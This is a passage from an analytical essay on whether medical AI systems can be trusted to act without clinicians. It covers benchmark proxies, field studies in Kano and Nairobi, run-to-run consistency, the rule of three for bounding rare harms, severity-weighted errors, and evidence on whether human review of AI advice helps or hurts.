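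Both benchmarks are much better than exam questions, but they still score written plans, so they don't involve sending prescriptions to a pharmacy or dealing with patients who miss a blood test. Bian and colleagues write that their scores "do not justify autonomous diagnosis or treatment", and Li and colleagues intended CardioBench for comparing models and finding errors, not for autonomous decisions.

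### Four verdicts on the same care plans

Agreement with a clinician and a score on a rubric are proxies for what matters, which is whether patients get better. Medicine often relies on proxies. For example, doctors treat blood pressure as a proxy for stroke risk because trials have shown that lowering one lowers the other. Developers would need similar evidence that patients do better when an AI's rubric score rises or when it agrees with clinicians more often.

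*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually good check on such proxies because the researchers judged the same care plans in several ways. It is a working paper and has not been peer reviewed. The study covered 660 visits to two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in early 2025. A community health worker, who has a three-year diploma, saw each patient first and wrote a plan, then revised it after a language model commented on it. A physician at the clinic then examined the patient independently, treated them, and later rated both of the health worker's plans without being told which was which.

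The health workers changed their prescriptions in 54% of visits and their diagnoses in 41% in response to the advice. People disagree about whether the changes helped.

| Source of the verdict | Effect of the AI's advice |
|---|---|
| Health workers who wrote the plans | Helped provide better care in 95% of visits |
| Academic physicians reading notes on 59 selected patients | Share of plans with any error fell by 15.8 points |
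| Clinic physicians who had treated the same 59 patients | Fell by 3.6 points, not statistically significant |
| Clinic physicians, 450 patients | Fell by 0.9 points, not statistically significant |
| Laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia | No significant improvement in who would get the right treatment |

The clinic physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, so there was plenty of room for improvement. They saw small gains, with slightly fewer plans leaving out a needed medicine or instruction. But the health workers also ordered more tests that the physicians considered useless. After the AI's advice, the health workers added 27 tests for anaemia, of which one was positive.

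Abaluck and colleagues cannot tell which group of physicians was right. Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whom the AI had prompted the health workers to treat. The academic physicians had more training than the clinic physicians and may have better understood the long-term benefit of treatment. But the clinic physicians had met the patients, and may have known that more aggressive treatment was unlikely to work. Neither verdict measures patients' health, because no patient received the care that the AI recommended. Yet a developer who had commissioned only the review of notes would have reported a clear success.

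Better inputs alone would not have fixed the system's weak results. To test whether the health workers had recorded too little for the AI to work with, the researchers regenerated the advice from the clinic physicians' own notes of symptoms and examinations. The suggestions about laboratory tests improved somewhat, but most of the gap remained.

### Whether better benchmarks would close the gap

If exam questions are too easy and simulated patients too tidy, the natural response is to write better tests. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark whose questions can be regenerated, which should make memorised answers less useful. The action lists in RESPClinBench and CardioBench expose omissions that a general impression of quality would miss. On this view, the gap between test and use comes from faults in the tests and should shrink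 as they become more realistic.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) instead attributes the gap to assumptions that evaluators leave unstated. Some are task assumptions, which concern the conversation, for example that patients will describe their symptoms as a doctor would. Evaluators can check these by collecting real conversations, and can then improve the benchmark. Others are outcome assumptions, which concern what happens afterwards, for example that the patient will follow the advice, or that a good rubric score means better health. The paper argues that no benchmark, however well designed, can settle these, because they depend on how people behave.

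Raman and colleagues break down the drop from 95% to 34% in Bean and colleagues' experiment. The models' success rate fell from 95% to 83% when messages written by participants replaced the doctors' descriptions, and to 64% when a full conversation replaced the single message. They attribute the remaining 30-point drop to the person, rather than the model, giving the final answer. A better benchmark could therefore capture about half of the drop, but only studies of real behaviour could capture the rest.

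Part of this claim is true by definition. If outcome assumptions are the ones that require data from beyond the conversation, a benchmark made of conversations can't test them. The practical question is how much of the gap these assumptions account for, and the answer will vary from one use to another. Raman and colleagues say that their numbers may not generalise. The "deployment" in their example was also an online experiment with imaginary symptoms, so it can't show how far performance would fall with patients.

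The 30 points in particular would not carry over to a system that acts by itself. They arose because participants overlooked or rejected good suggestions, and a system that sends prescriptions straight to a pharmacy gives patients no suggestion to overlook or reject. A good outcome instead assumes that the patient collects the tablets, takes them as directed, and reports any side effect before it becomes serious.

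Some unsupervised uses raise far fewer questions that need behavioural studies. Software that grades retinal photographs gets its input from a camera, and evaluators can compare its answers with what specialists later found in the same eyes. A large collection of stored images could test this grading quite well if the images came from the same cameras and kinds of patient that the software will be used with. The test would not show whether patients referred by the software ever see a specialist, but that is a narrower uncertainty than those raised by a chat about symptoms.

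Raman and colleagues have the better argument about systems that talk to patients. These conversations are hard to reproduce, as Bean and colleagues found with their simulated patients. Stored transcripts of real conversations only partly solve this, because they share the limits of other old records. Even a perfect imitation of the conversation would not show whether the patient's health improved. Bian and colleagues acknowledge that their own benchmark does not measure patient outcomes or what clinicians do.

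Raman and colleagues propose that benchmark designers publish a short card with each test. The card would state who wrote the cases, whether they contain all the necessary information, whether the model gets one message or a conversation, whether its answer counts as the final decision, and what outcome the evaluators measured. A hospital would then mark which of these conditions hold in its clinics. If an important one does not, the hospital would collect conversations or run a trial before relying on the score. Nobody has yet shown that such cards improve decisions, but they take little effort to produce, and filling one in for the exam score of 96% would show fairly plainly that the score is irrelevant to prescription renewals.

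### Studies with real patients

Prospective studies of language models in care avoid many of these problems because real patients supply the inputs. Abaluck and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that had tried language-model decision support in a live clinic. One took place at Penda Health, a network of primary and urgent care centres in Nairobi. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda first used decision trees to remind clinicians about common conditions, but the rules could not cover the variety of cases. It then moved to a language model, and revised the first version so that advice would appear at important decisions without wearing clinicians out with alerts.

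The revised system, AI Consult, reviewed urgent care visits in the background. Handler reports that it reduced diagnostic and treatment errors across tens of thousands of patients. This is among the most encouraging results for medical AI in ordinary care, and the study was much larger than the one in Kano. But Abaluck and colleagues point out that the Penda researchers identified errors by reviewing records afterwards, and a reviewer can't see what the clinician failed to notice or write down. In Kano, reviewers using that method rated the AI much more favorably than the physicians who had met the patients did.

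The Penda result is also about clinicians who use AI. A clinician examined each patient and decided whether to act on the advice, and Penda worked closely with its clinicians to get them to use the system. We can't tell from the study how many errors there would have been if AI Consult had treated the patients itself.

A test of AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic AI, came closer to independent work. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE took histories by text chat from patients with urgent concerns before their appointments at an academic primary care practice, and presented possible diagnoses to them. Its lists of diagnoses and its management plans were similar in overall quality to those of the primary care physicians, even though it had no access to health records. Its diagnostic accuracy was also high when checked against final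 diagnoses established by later tests, which is a better standard than agreement with a physician.

The inputs and user in this study match unsupervised use much more closely than anything in an exam. Real patients described real complaints in their own words, and AMIE had to find out the rest. Its actions match less closely, because AMIE proposed management plans but physicians remained responsible for the patients' care. The researchers call the work an initial feasibility study and ask for larger comparisons in other settings.

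Raman and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Tiller and colleagues as evidence of a gap between evaluation and deployment. That paper audits the accuracy, references and readability of chatbots' answers, so it is evidence about the quality of the text, not about what happens to patients in care.

In the Kano, Nairobi and AMIE studies, the AI's plans reached patients only through a clinician. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study had no clinician to help them, but they were not ill. A prospective trial in which the AI decides alone, on the task it is meant to do, would test the second premise directly.

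## How many cases it takes to rule out rare serious harm

The developer's third premise is that the test was large and varied enough to reveal serious harm. Even a trial that reproduces the real task exactly can be too small to reveal serious harm that is rare. Developers often defend the premise by citing consistent results, which don't establish it, because "consistent" has several meanings and a system can be consistent in all of them and still occasionally do serious harm.

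### What "consistent" can mean

A system is consistent across datasets and sites if it does about as well in a rural clinic as in the hospital that supplied its test cases. It is consistent across patient groups if it does about as well for, say, people with kidney disease as for people without. It is consistent across repeated runs if it gives the same answer whenever it receives the same case. Language models can give different answers to the same case because they usually choose each word partly at random.

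A system can be consistent when it repeats the same cases but not when it moves to a different set. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for telephone triage, the decision whether a caller needs an ambulance, an appointment or care at home. A language model, GPT-5.2, reads a note of the call and answers the questions in a nurses' guideline, and a fixed rule turns the answers into a decision. On 50 scenarios written to fit the guideline, the system was 98% accurate. When the researchers ran each scenario ten times and scored only the broad level of urgency, it was right every time on 47 of them. But on two sets of cases from other researchers, its accuracy was 41% and 58%. Clinical experts thought those cases lacked details that a nurse would have asked about, which partly excuses the low accuracy, although real callers leave out details too.

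Average accuracy also doesn't show whether errors are concentrated in the same cases or spread across all of them. Suppose a system averages 95% accuracy over many runs on the same cases. If every case fails independently one time in twenty, the chance that a given case is right five times in a row is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If the same 5% of cases fail every time, the other 95% are right all five times.

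Running each case several times and taking the majority answer is an easy way to reduce random errors. With three independent runs, the majority would be wrong only 0.7% of the time. Repetition doesn't help with cases the system always gets wrong. Someone has to find out what those cases have in common, then fix the system or send such patients to a clinician.

### How often models change their answers

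Janiszewski and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 without the guideline, again ten times on the same 50 scenarios. It averaged 66% correct. It was right every time on 28 scenarios, wrong every time on 12, and sometimes right on the other 10. The 12 scenarios it always got wrong accounted for about 70% of its errors, so a majority vote across the ten runs would have left most errors in place.

Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026) found more variation in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*. They gave four models summaries of 107 real cancer cases from a South Korean hospital. Each model chose among five options, including surgery and chemotherapy, four times per case in separate sessions. Later answers differed from the first 12.8% of the time for Gemini 3 Pro, the most stable model, and 30.2% for GPT-4o, the least stable. Which model best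 matched the hospital's cancer team also depended on whether the researchers counted each model's first answer or its most common one, so a developer who ran each case only once could have picked a different model than one who ran it several times.

Some of this variation reflects hard cases. Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, deliberately chose four decisions on which doctors differ. One was whether a 72-year-old woman should restart the blood thinner apixaban before going home, two days after doctors had treated a bleeding ulcer. Three of the six models usually recommended restarting it and three usually recommended against it, and four gave different answers across five runs. Either choice may be defensible, but if an unsupervised system behaved like this, whether she went home on the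 drug would depend partly on chance.

A model's repeated runs tend to agree more on questions with clearer answers. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models each sorted 50 written cases three times and gave the same result all three times for 78% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) asked models about Australian clinical rules, such as who qualifies for a funded vaccine, and two identical runs of one model agreed on 97.2% of answers.

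These percentages are not directly comparable because the researchers used different numbers of runs. A case that fails one time in twenty has a 23% chance of failing at least once in five runs and a 40% chance in ten. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends also reporting how often a pair of runs disagrees, which doesn't automatically rise with the number of runs.

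Their own experiment tested actions rather than answers. They ran each of 50 tasks five times with small models that could order tests and medicines in a test version of a hospital record system. One model, set to allow more randomness, placed orders in 43 of the tasks. In 28 of these, a code, dose or laboratory test differed between runs, and in 26 the model placed an order on some runs but not on others. In 22, the benchmark recorded the same "fail" every time even though the orders had changed. This model passed only 18% of its runs, so its rates are not a reliable guide to commercial systems, but the experiment shows that a pass-or-fail score can miss changes in what happens to the patient.

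A stable average is equally uninformative about individual patients. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) reports five runs of a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard deviation of the overall score was at most 0.4 points, but two runs gave the same question an identical score only about 80% to 92% of the time, with gains on some questions offsetting losses on others.

A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) found that Gemma 2 was the most consistent of several small models when researchers reworded the questions, but also the least accurate, with scores between 33% and 43.5%.

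### The rule of three

Suppose that a test finds no serious harm at all. The true rate could still be above zero, and simple mathematics shows how far above. Let *p* be the chance that one decision causes serious harm, and let *n* be the number of independent cases in the test. The chance of seeing no harm is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

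*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

With no harm in 500 cases, the bound is 3/500, or 0.6%, which is 6,000 harmful decisions per million. This doesn't mean that the system harms 0.6% of patients, and its true rate might be zero. It means that a system with a rate of 0.6% would still have a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 500 cases without harming anyone. (The 0.7% in the Doctronic preprint fits a stricter version of the same calculation, with 3.7 in place of 3.)

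| Harm-free cases | Harm rate the test can exclude | Harmful decisions per million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 167 | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

Excluding a rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 cases without serious harm. If one patient is seriously harmed, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and excluding the same rate takes about 47,000 cases. The first review phase of Utah's Doctronic pilot, with 250 renewals, could exclude only rates above 1.2%, even if no renewal caused serious harm.

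Estimating ordinary accuracy takes far fewer cases, but still more than many tests contain. The best model in Epstein's test answered 127 of 137 scored questions correctly, or 92.7%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 87.1% to 96.0%, so he could not tell whether the model met his standard of 95% accuracy.

### Harms that reviewers miss

The rule assumes that reviewers notice every harm. If they detect only a share *s* of harms, recorded harms occur at a rate of *p* × *s*, where *p* is the true rate. A test of *n* cases with no recorded harm limits *p* × *s* to 3/*n*, so the bound on *p* is 3/(*n* × *s*). If reviewers catch half of all harms, 500 cases with no recorded harm give a bound of 1.2%, and excluding a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 60,000 such cases. If they catch a fifth, it takes 150,000.

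The value of *s* is hard to know. A developer could estimate it by planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers find, but the estimate would apply only to the kinds of error the developer thought to plant. If the harm comes from a medicine the patient forgot to mention, *s* is close to zero unless somebody contacts the patient later, so collecting more chat transcripts barely helps.

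Reviewers also raise false alarms. Epstein's answer key contained an outdated rule on how long a teenager who has had rheumatic fever needs preventive treatment, so 19 of 28 models were marked wrong for giving the current rule. He later corrected the key. An error like this hardly affects a test of average accuracy. But if reviewers wrongly report harm in 1 case in 1,000, they will raise about 30 false alarms in 30,000 cases. If the real rate of harm is 1 in 10,000, those cases will include only about three real harms, so every alarm needs a careful second investigation.

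### Repeated errors and small groups

The more serious weakness of the rule is that it assumes cases are independent. Doctors differ in the mistakes they make, but an AI system tends to repeat its mistake wherever the same situation arises. Suppose a system uses the wrong dose rule for one drug in patients with kidney failure. If the test includes no such patient, the mistake will not appear, even in 30,000 harm-free cases. Once the system is in use, it may make the same mistake with every such patient, at every clinic, until somebody notices.

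Different systems can also share a mistake. All 28 of Epstein's models were wrong about a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults, and 25 gave the same superseded rule. When he supplied the current rule, all 28 answered correctly. Systems also shared a mistake in *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), where 16 AI systems investigated hospital records. One patient had liver disease and fluid in the abdomen, but the record contained no test of the fluid, so nobody could tell whether it was infected. Thirteen systems still gave a definite answer to the question about this patient, and seven of them wrongly said infection had been ruled out. Agreement between several AI systems is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses.

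Rerunning cases does not solve this problem. Fifty scenarios run ten times each produce 500 answers but cover only 50 situations, so the bound for a new situation is nearer to 3/50, or 6%, than to 3/500, or 0.6%. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice Using Prompts* ran every case ten times per model, a sensible way to measure variation. But the set contained only two emergencies, so even a perfect record on them would be very weak evidence about emergencies in general.

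A rough correction for cases that resemble one another is to divide *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. Here *m* is the number of cases in each cluster (such as a clinic, drug or type of request), and *r* is the correlation between outcomes within a cluster, from 0 for unrelated cases to 1 for exact repeats. With 30 clusters of 1,000 cases and a correlation of only 0.01, the divisor is about 11. The 30,000 cases then count as roughly 2,700, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. Developers rarely know *r* in advance, but the calculation is still useful for showing how much even a weak correlation matters.

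A large test may also include too few patients from some groups. If 1% of the 30,000 cases involve people with severe kidney disease, the test includes only 300 of them. With no harm among those 300, the upper bound for the group is 1%, a hundred times the bound for everyone. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 patients with severe kidney disease. A developer who took patients as they came would need three million cases to find that many, so it makes more sense to seek out high-risk patients.

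Averages within a group have the same weakness. On Epstein's 20 questions about Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health, the models scored 79.5%, against 69.8% on the other questions. Those 20 questions came mostly from easier topics. After he allowed for this, the difference could have been anywhere from 7.5 points worse to 15.2 points better. The 20 also included the vaccine question that every model got wrong, so the group's average looked reassuring even though the models' answers were wrong for every adult the vaccine rule covered.

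### Errors that matter more than others

Accuracy counts every error equally, but an unnecessary trip to hospital is usually much less serious than a missed heart attack. Suppose two triage systems each handle 10,000 callers, and a panel of clinicians decides that missing an emergency is 50 times as bad as sending someone to hospital needlessly.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% | 94% |
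| Needless hospital visits | 200 | 580 |
| Missed emergencies | 100 | 20 |
| Expected harm, in units of one needless visit | 5,200 | 1,580 |

System A makes half as many errors as System B but causes more than three times as much expected harm. The weight of 50 is debatable, but System A is worse whenever a missed emergency is at least five times as bad as a needless visit.

Something like this happened on a small scale in the telephone triage study. On the 50 scenarios, the full system made one error, rating a caller as less urgent than the reference answer did. A simpler version, in which the model read the whole guideline and chose for itself, made three errors, all in the cautious direction. The simpler version arguably did better despite making more errors, but a single error can't settle which system is safer. On all 566 scenarios, the full system made fewer errors in both directions.

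Researchers who recognise that some errors are safer than others don't always reflect this in their scoring. *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* explains that rating a patient as too urgent is safer than rating them as not urgent enough. Yet it ranks 23 models first by the number of correct answers, and breaks ties by penalising excessive urgency before insufficient urgency.

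A confident wrong answer is also worse than an admission of ignorance if a human can take over the case. In Epstein's test, Claude Haiku 5.5 was right only 54.7% of the time but declined to answer 20.4% of the questions. It gave fewer confident wrong answers than ten models with higher accuracy. (He ran it through a different service from most of the others, which may have affected how often it declined.)

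Severity weights involve value judgements, so a developer should publish the number of errors at each severity level as well as the weighted total. Each level can then have its own limit. A 1% rate of needless blood tests may be tolerable, but the limit for fatal drug interactions must be far lower, and only that limit requires tens of thousands of cases to check.

### What to compare the harm rate with

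Supporters of unsupervised AI can reply that nobody requires a doctor to show 30,000 harm-free cases. Human error rates are also poorly known, and they are often high where researchers have measured them. Five expert nurses who answered the same 50 triage scenarios as Janiszewski and colleagues' system chose the reference answer 94.4% of the time, missing it about once in 18 answers. The clinic physicians in Kano found errors in most of the health workers' original plans.

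Zero harm is the wrong standard, as the reply says. The limit should depend on the measured rate of harm in current care. If clinicians cause serious harm in 1 of every 1,000 prescription renewals, a regulator who insisted on a limit of 1 in 10,000 would reject a system five times safer than the clinicians. Meeting a limit of 1 in 1,000 would take only about 3,000 cases with no serious harm. Even that test is demanding, because a system exactly as safe as the clinicians would have just a 5% chance of passing it. Comparing the system directly with clinicians is a fairer way to show that it is about as good as current care than requiring it to cause no harm.

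But no one can conclude that the AI is better without knowing the human error rate. The nurses' figure can't be used as the rate of harm in prescription renewal, because it measures mismatches with a reference answer on written notes, in a different task. Doctronic or Utah would need to compare a sample of clinicians' ordinary renewals with the AI's renewals for similar patients. Reviewers would have to apply the same definition of harm to both and follow both groups of patients for the same length of time. If they examined the AI's renewals closely but the clinicians' only after a complaint, they would miss a larger share of the harm clinicians caused, and the clinicians would look safer than they are.

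Reviewers would also disagree. In *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification*, 228 anaesthesiologists graded how ill 20 fictional patients were, and at least 70% chose the same grade for only five of the patients. Two clinicians who independently reviewed 25 of Chatrath and colleagues' cases agreed on 80% of verdicts. Some apparent errors, by humans or AI, are differences of opinion, which is a good reason to count events such as bleeds, strokes and emergency admissions as well as reviewers' verdicts.

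Equal average rates would not mean equal risk for every patient. Clinicians' mistakes are probably spread more widely because different people make them, while the AI's could fall mainly on patients who take a particular drug or have a particular condition. The comparison with current care therefore has to assess each high-risk group separately, with enough patients in each to detect a difference that matters.

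## What human review adds and what removing it changes

The developer's fourth premise is that the results did not depend on a human who will be absent once the system works alone. Clinicians can improve a result by correcting the AI's mistakes or by supplying something it needs, such as a physical examination. Four authors in the medical journal JAMA have argued that correction makes care less safe, contrary to the seemingly obvious view that removing it gives up some safety for speed or lower cost.

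### The argument that doctors make good AI worse

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (August 2026), Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla claim that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing in line with guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it lose skill. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two together, and that a human who is there to correct its errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

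Part of their explanation is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override an algorithm even after hearing that it is more accurate. According to Medical Economics, they report that about 75% of studies on the topic found this tendency, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. A doctor who overrides a correct answer may introduce an error. Emanuel said in an interview (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*) that the better AI becomes, the more likely it is that a doctor's correction is the mistake.

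According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), those who make this claim make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. They also accept that surgery and other physical procedures still need people. They forecast that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

Most of their evidence comes from written cases and simulated patients. In one study, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In another, a Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In one randomised trial with real patients, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their optimal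 dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days under standard care. This is good evidence for automating a narrow task, but the trial compared AI with standard care, not with AI whose doses a doctor reviewed.

The paper is also selective about evidence from older models. It sets aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is reasonable, but some of the paper's own favourable evidence comes from GPT-4, which newer models have also replaced.

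Two of the four authors could profit if regulators accept the argument. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile opinion piece, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, a firm that invests in healthcare. The physician Vinay Prasad replies that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. The conflict still matters, but the authors' central claim is about published experiments, which anyone can check.

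### The replies

The American Medical Association (AMA) rejects the conclusion. At its 2026 annual meeting, it adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker, and physicians should oversee it whenever it is used in patient care. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room. The American College of Physicians similarly said that AI should not replace physicians' decision-making (ACP, 2024), and a second paper, published two weeks after the essay, asks doctors to keep their independent judgement (ACP, 2026). According to ICT&health's *ACP sets ethical guideposts for AI in medical practice* (2026), the reasoning is that technically correct answers are only part of care, and doctors must also weigh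 a patient's circumstances, values and preferences.

The essay denies that doctors' corrections usually improve on the AI, and neither organisation shows that they do. Both organisations also represent doctors, whose work is at stake. Whyte has a better reply, quoted in The Medical Republic, that Emanuel may be right about the tasks but "medicine is not a collection of tasks". The two sides therefore disagree less than the headlines suggest. AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) says its aim is not to preserve every task physicians perform today, and asks physicians to help decide which responsibilities technology can safely support.

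In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji makes the more damaging objection that many studies in which AI beats physicians measure processes rather than patients' health. Hospitals have spent decades trying to improve quality by measuring processes, such as whether doctors order the recommended test, and have learned that better scores often fail to produce better health. Ranji cites a randomised trial of LLM decision support in Kenyan primary care clinics, where the AI improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but made no difference to how often treatment failed.

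Clinicians used the AI in that trial, so we can't infer from it how AI alone would have done. Emanuel could even argue that the clinicians made poor use of good advice. But Ranji's objection applies to every comparison of diagnostic scores, including those in which doctors score higher. Emanuel agrees that AI needs more testing in real care, and told Southwick that the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment is hindering such studies.

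### When review lowers the error rate

Whether correction helps depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. The error rate after review is

*e* × (1 − *c*) + *f* × (1 − *e*)

which adds the errors she misses to the errors she introduces. Review therefore lowers the error rate only if

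*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose the AI is wrong 4% of the time and the reviewer corrects half of its errors. If she also overrides 3% of its correct outputs, the error rate after review is 2% + 2.88%, or about 4.9%, and patients would be better off without her review. If she overrides only 1%, the rate is 2% + 0.96%, or about 3.0%, and her review helps. The table keeps *c*, the share of errors she corrects, at 50% and varies the quality of the AI.

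| AI's error rate | After review, if *f* is 1% | After review, if *f* is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.9% | 7.7% |
| 4% | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

Emanuel is right that the same reviewer can improve a mediocre system's results and worsen an excellent one's. If the AI is right 99.9% of the time, a reviewer who catches half of its errors reduces errors overall only if she overrides fewer than one in 2,000 correct outputs.

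But the condition doesn't depend on how well the doctor performs alone. A doctor who would be wrong in 10% of cases by herself can still improve a system that is wrong in 4%, provided she overrides it only when she has a good reason, such as an allergy missing from the record. So the essay's rule, that AI alone is best once it is better than humans alone, is a generalisation about how people tend to behave, and it could fail for a well-designed review. If a hospital required a stated reason for each override, that would probably reduce *f*, though it might also discourage some overrides that were needed.

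### More errors but less harm

The formula counts every error equally. Suppose an AI handles 10,000 prescription renewals and makes 400 errors, 50 severe and 350 minor. A reviewer corrects half of the errors. These include 45 of the severe ones, because dangerous doses tend to stand out. She also overrides 3% of the 9,600 correct renewals, and each of these 288 patients has to make an unnecessary appointment.

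| | AI alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Severe errors | 50 | 5 |
| Minor errors | 350 | 483 |
| All errors | 400 | 488 |
| Harm, if a severe error is 50 times as bad as a minor one | 2,850 | 733 |

Human review increased the number of errors by 22% but cut the harm by about three-quarters. That estimate of harm counts a severe error as 50 times as bad as a minor one, but review reduces harm here as long as a severe error is at least three times as bad.

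The result would change if one in six of the overrides interrupted a drug the patient urgently needed, such as apixaban, because the reviewer would then add 48 severe errors while removing 45. Developers and regulators deciding whether to keep review therefore need to know which errors reviewers catch and what happens to patients after an override.

### What experiments have found

The essay's main support is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments covered many fields besides medicine, and each measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than humans alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

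The average combines gains and losses. Where humans were better than the AI, the combination beat both, scoring 0.46 standard deviations above the humans alone. Where the AI was better, the combination scored 0.54 standard deviations below the AI alone. Both patterns appeared in one set of experiments that used the same design. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When they identified birds in photographs, they were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI.

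This supports the essay, but it doesn't settle how to review medical AI. In over 95% of the systems, a human received the AI's input and then made the whole decision, which gave the human many opportunities to override the AI. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend looking for better ways to divide the work between humans and AI, and do not conclude that combining them is a bad idea.

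Medical studies point in a similar direction, but less strongly. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the team rarely achieves all that its combined strengths would allow. According to Medical Economics, the review found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. This is a weaker claim than saying that doctors make AI's results worse, because the teams may have done as well as AI alone.

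The way doctors use the AI seems to matter a lot. epocrates reports that GPT-4 alone reached a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92%, while physicians who used it reached 76%. The scores appear to come from a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, which tested whether access to a model helped physicians more than conventional resources did. The trial did not test whether physicians could spot errors in a finished answer. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that many participants in studies of this kind had never used advanced generative AI.

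A later trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), *From Tool to Teammate*, tested workflows designed for collaboration, and the gap between AI alone and physicians using AI nearly disappeared. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that the 70 US physicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from either group that used it.

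Humans can also add information without the power to overrule the AI. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research that combined diagnoses from several people and several AI models. The mixed groups were the most accurate, because humans often knew the answer when the AI failed. A clinic could hardly convene a panel for every renewal, but the result suggests that a human opinion can be useful even when the AI is better on average.

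### Doctors who follow wrong advice

A reviewer may also fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Qazi and colleagues measured its effects in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

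Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the planted errors.

The trial shows that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than right advice, even among trained physicians who are free to ignore it. It can't show that wrong advice is worse than no advice, because no group worked without AI. Part of the gap may exist because correct answers helped the control group. The AI was also wrong in half of the treatment group's cases, far more often than any system a developer would propose to release. Reviewers might be less alert with a system that is nearly always right, and might catch an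 even smaller share of its errors.

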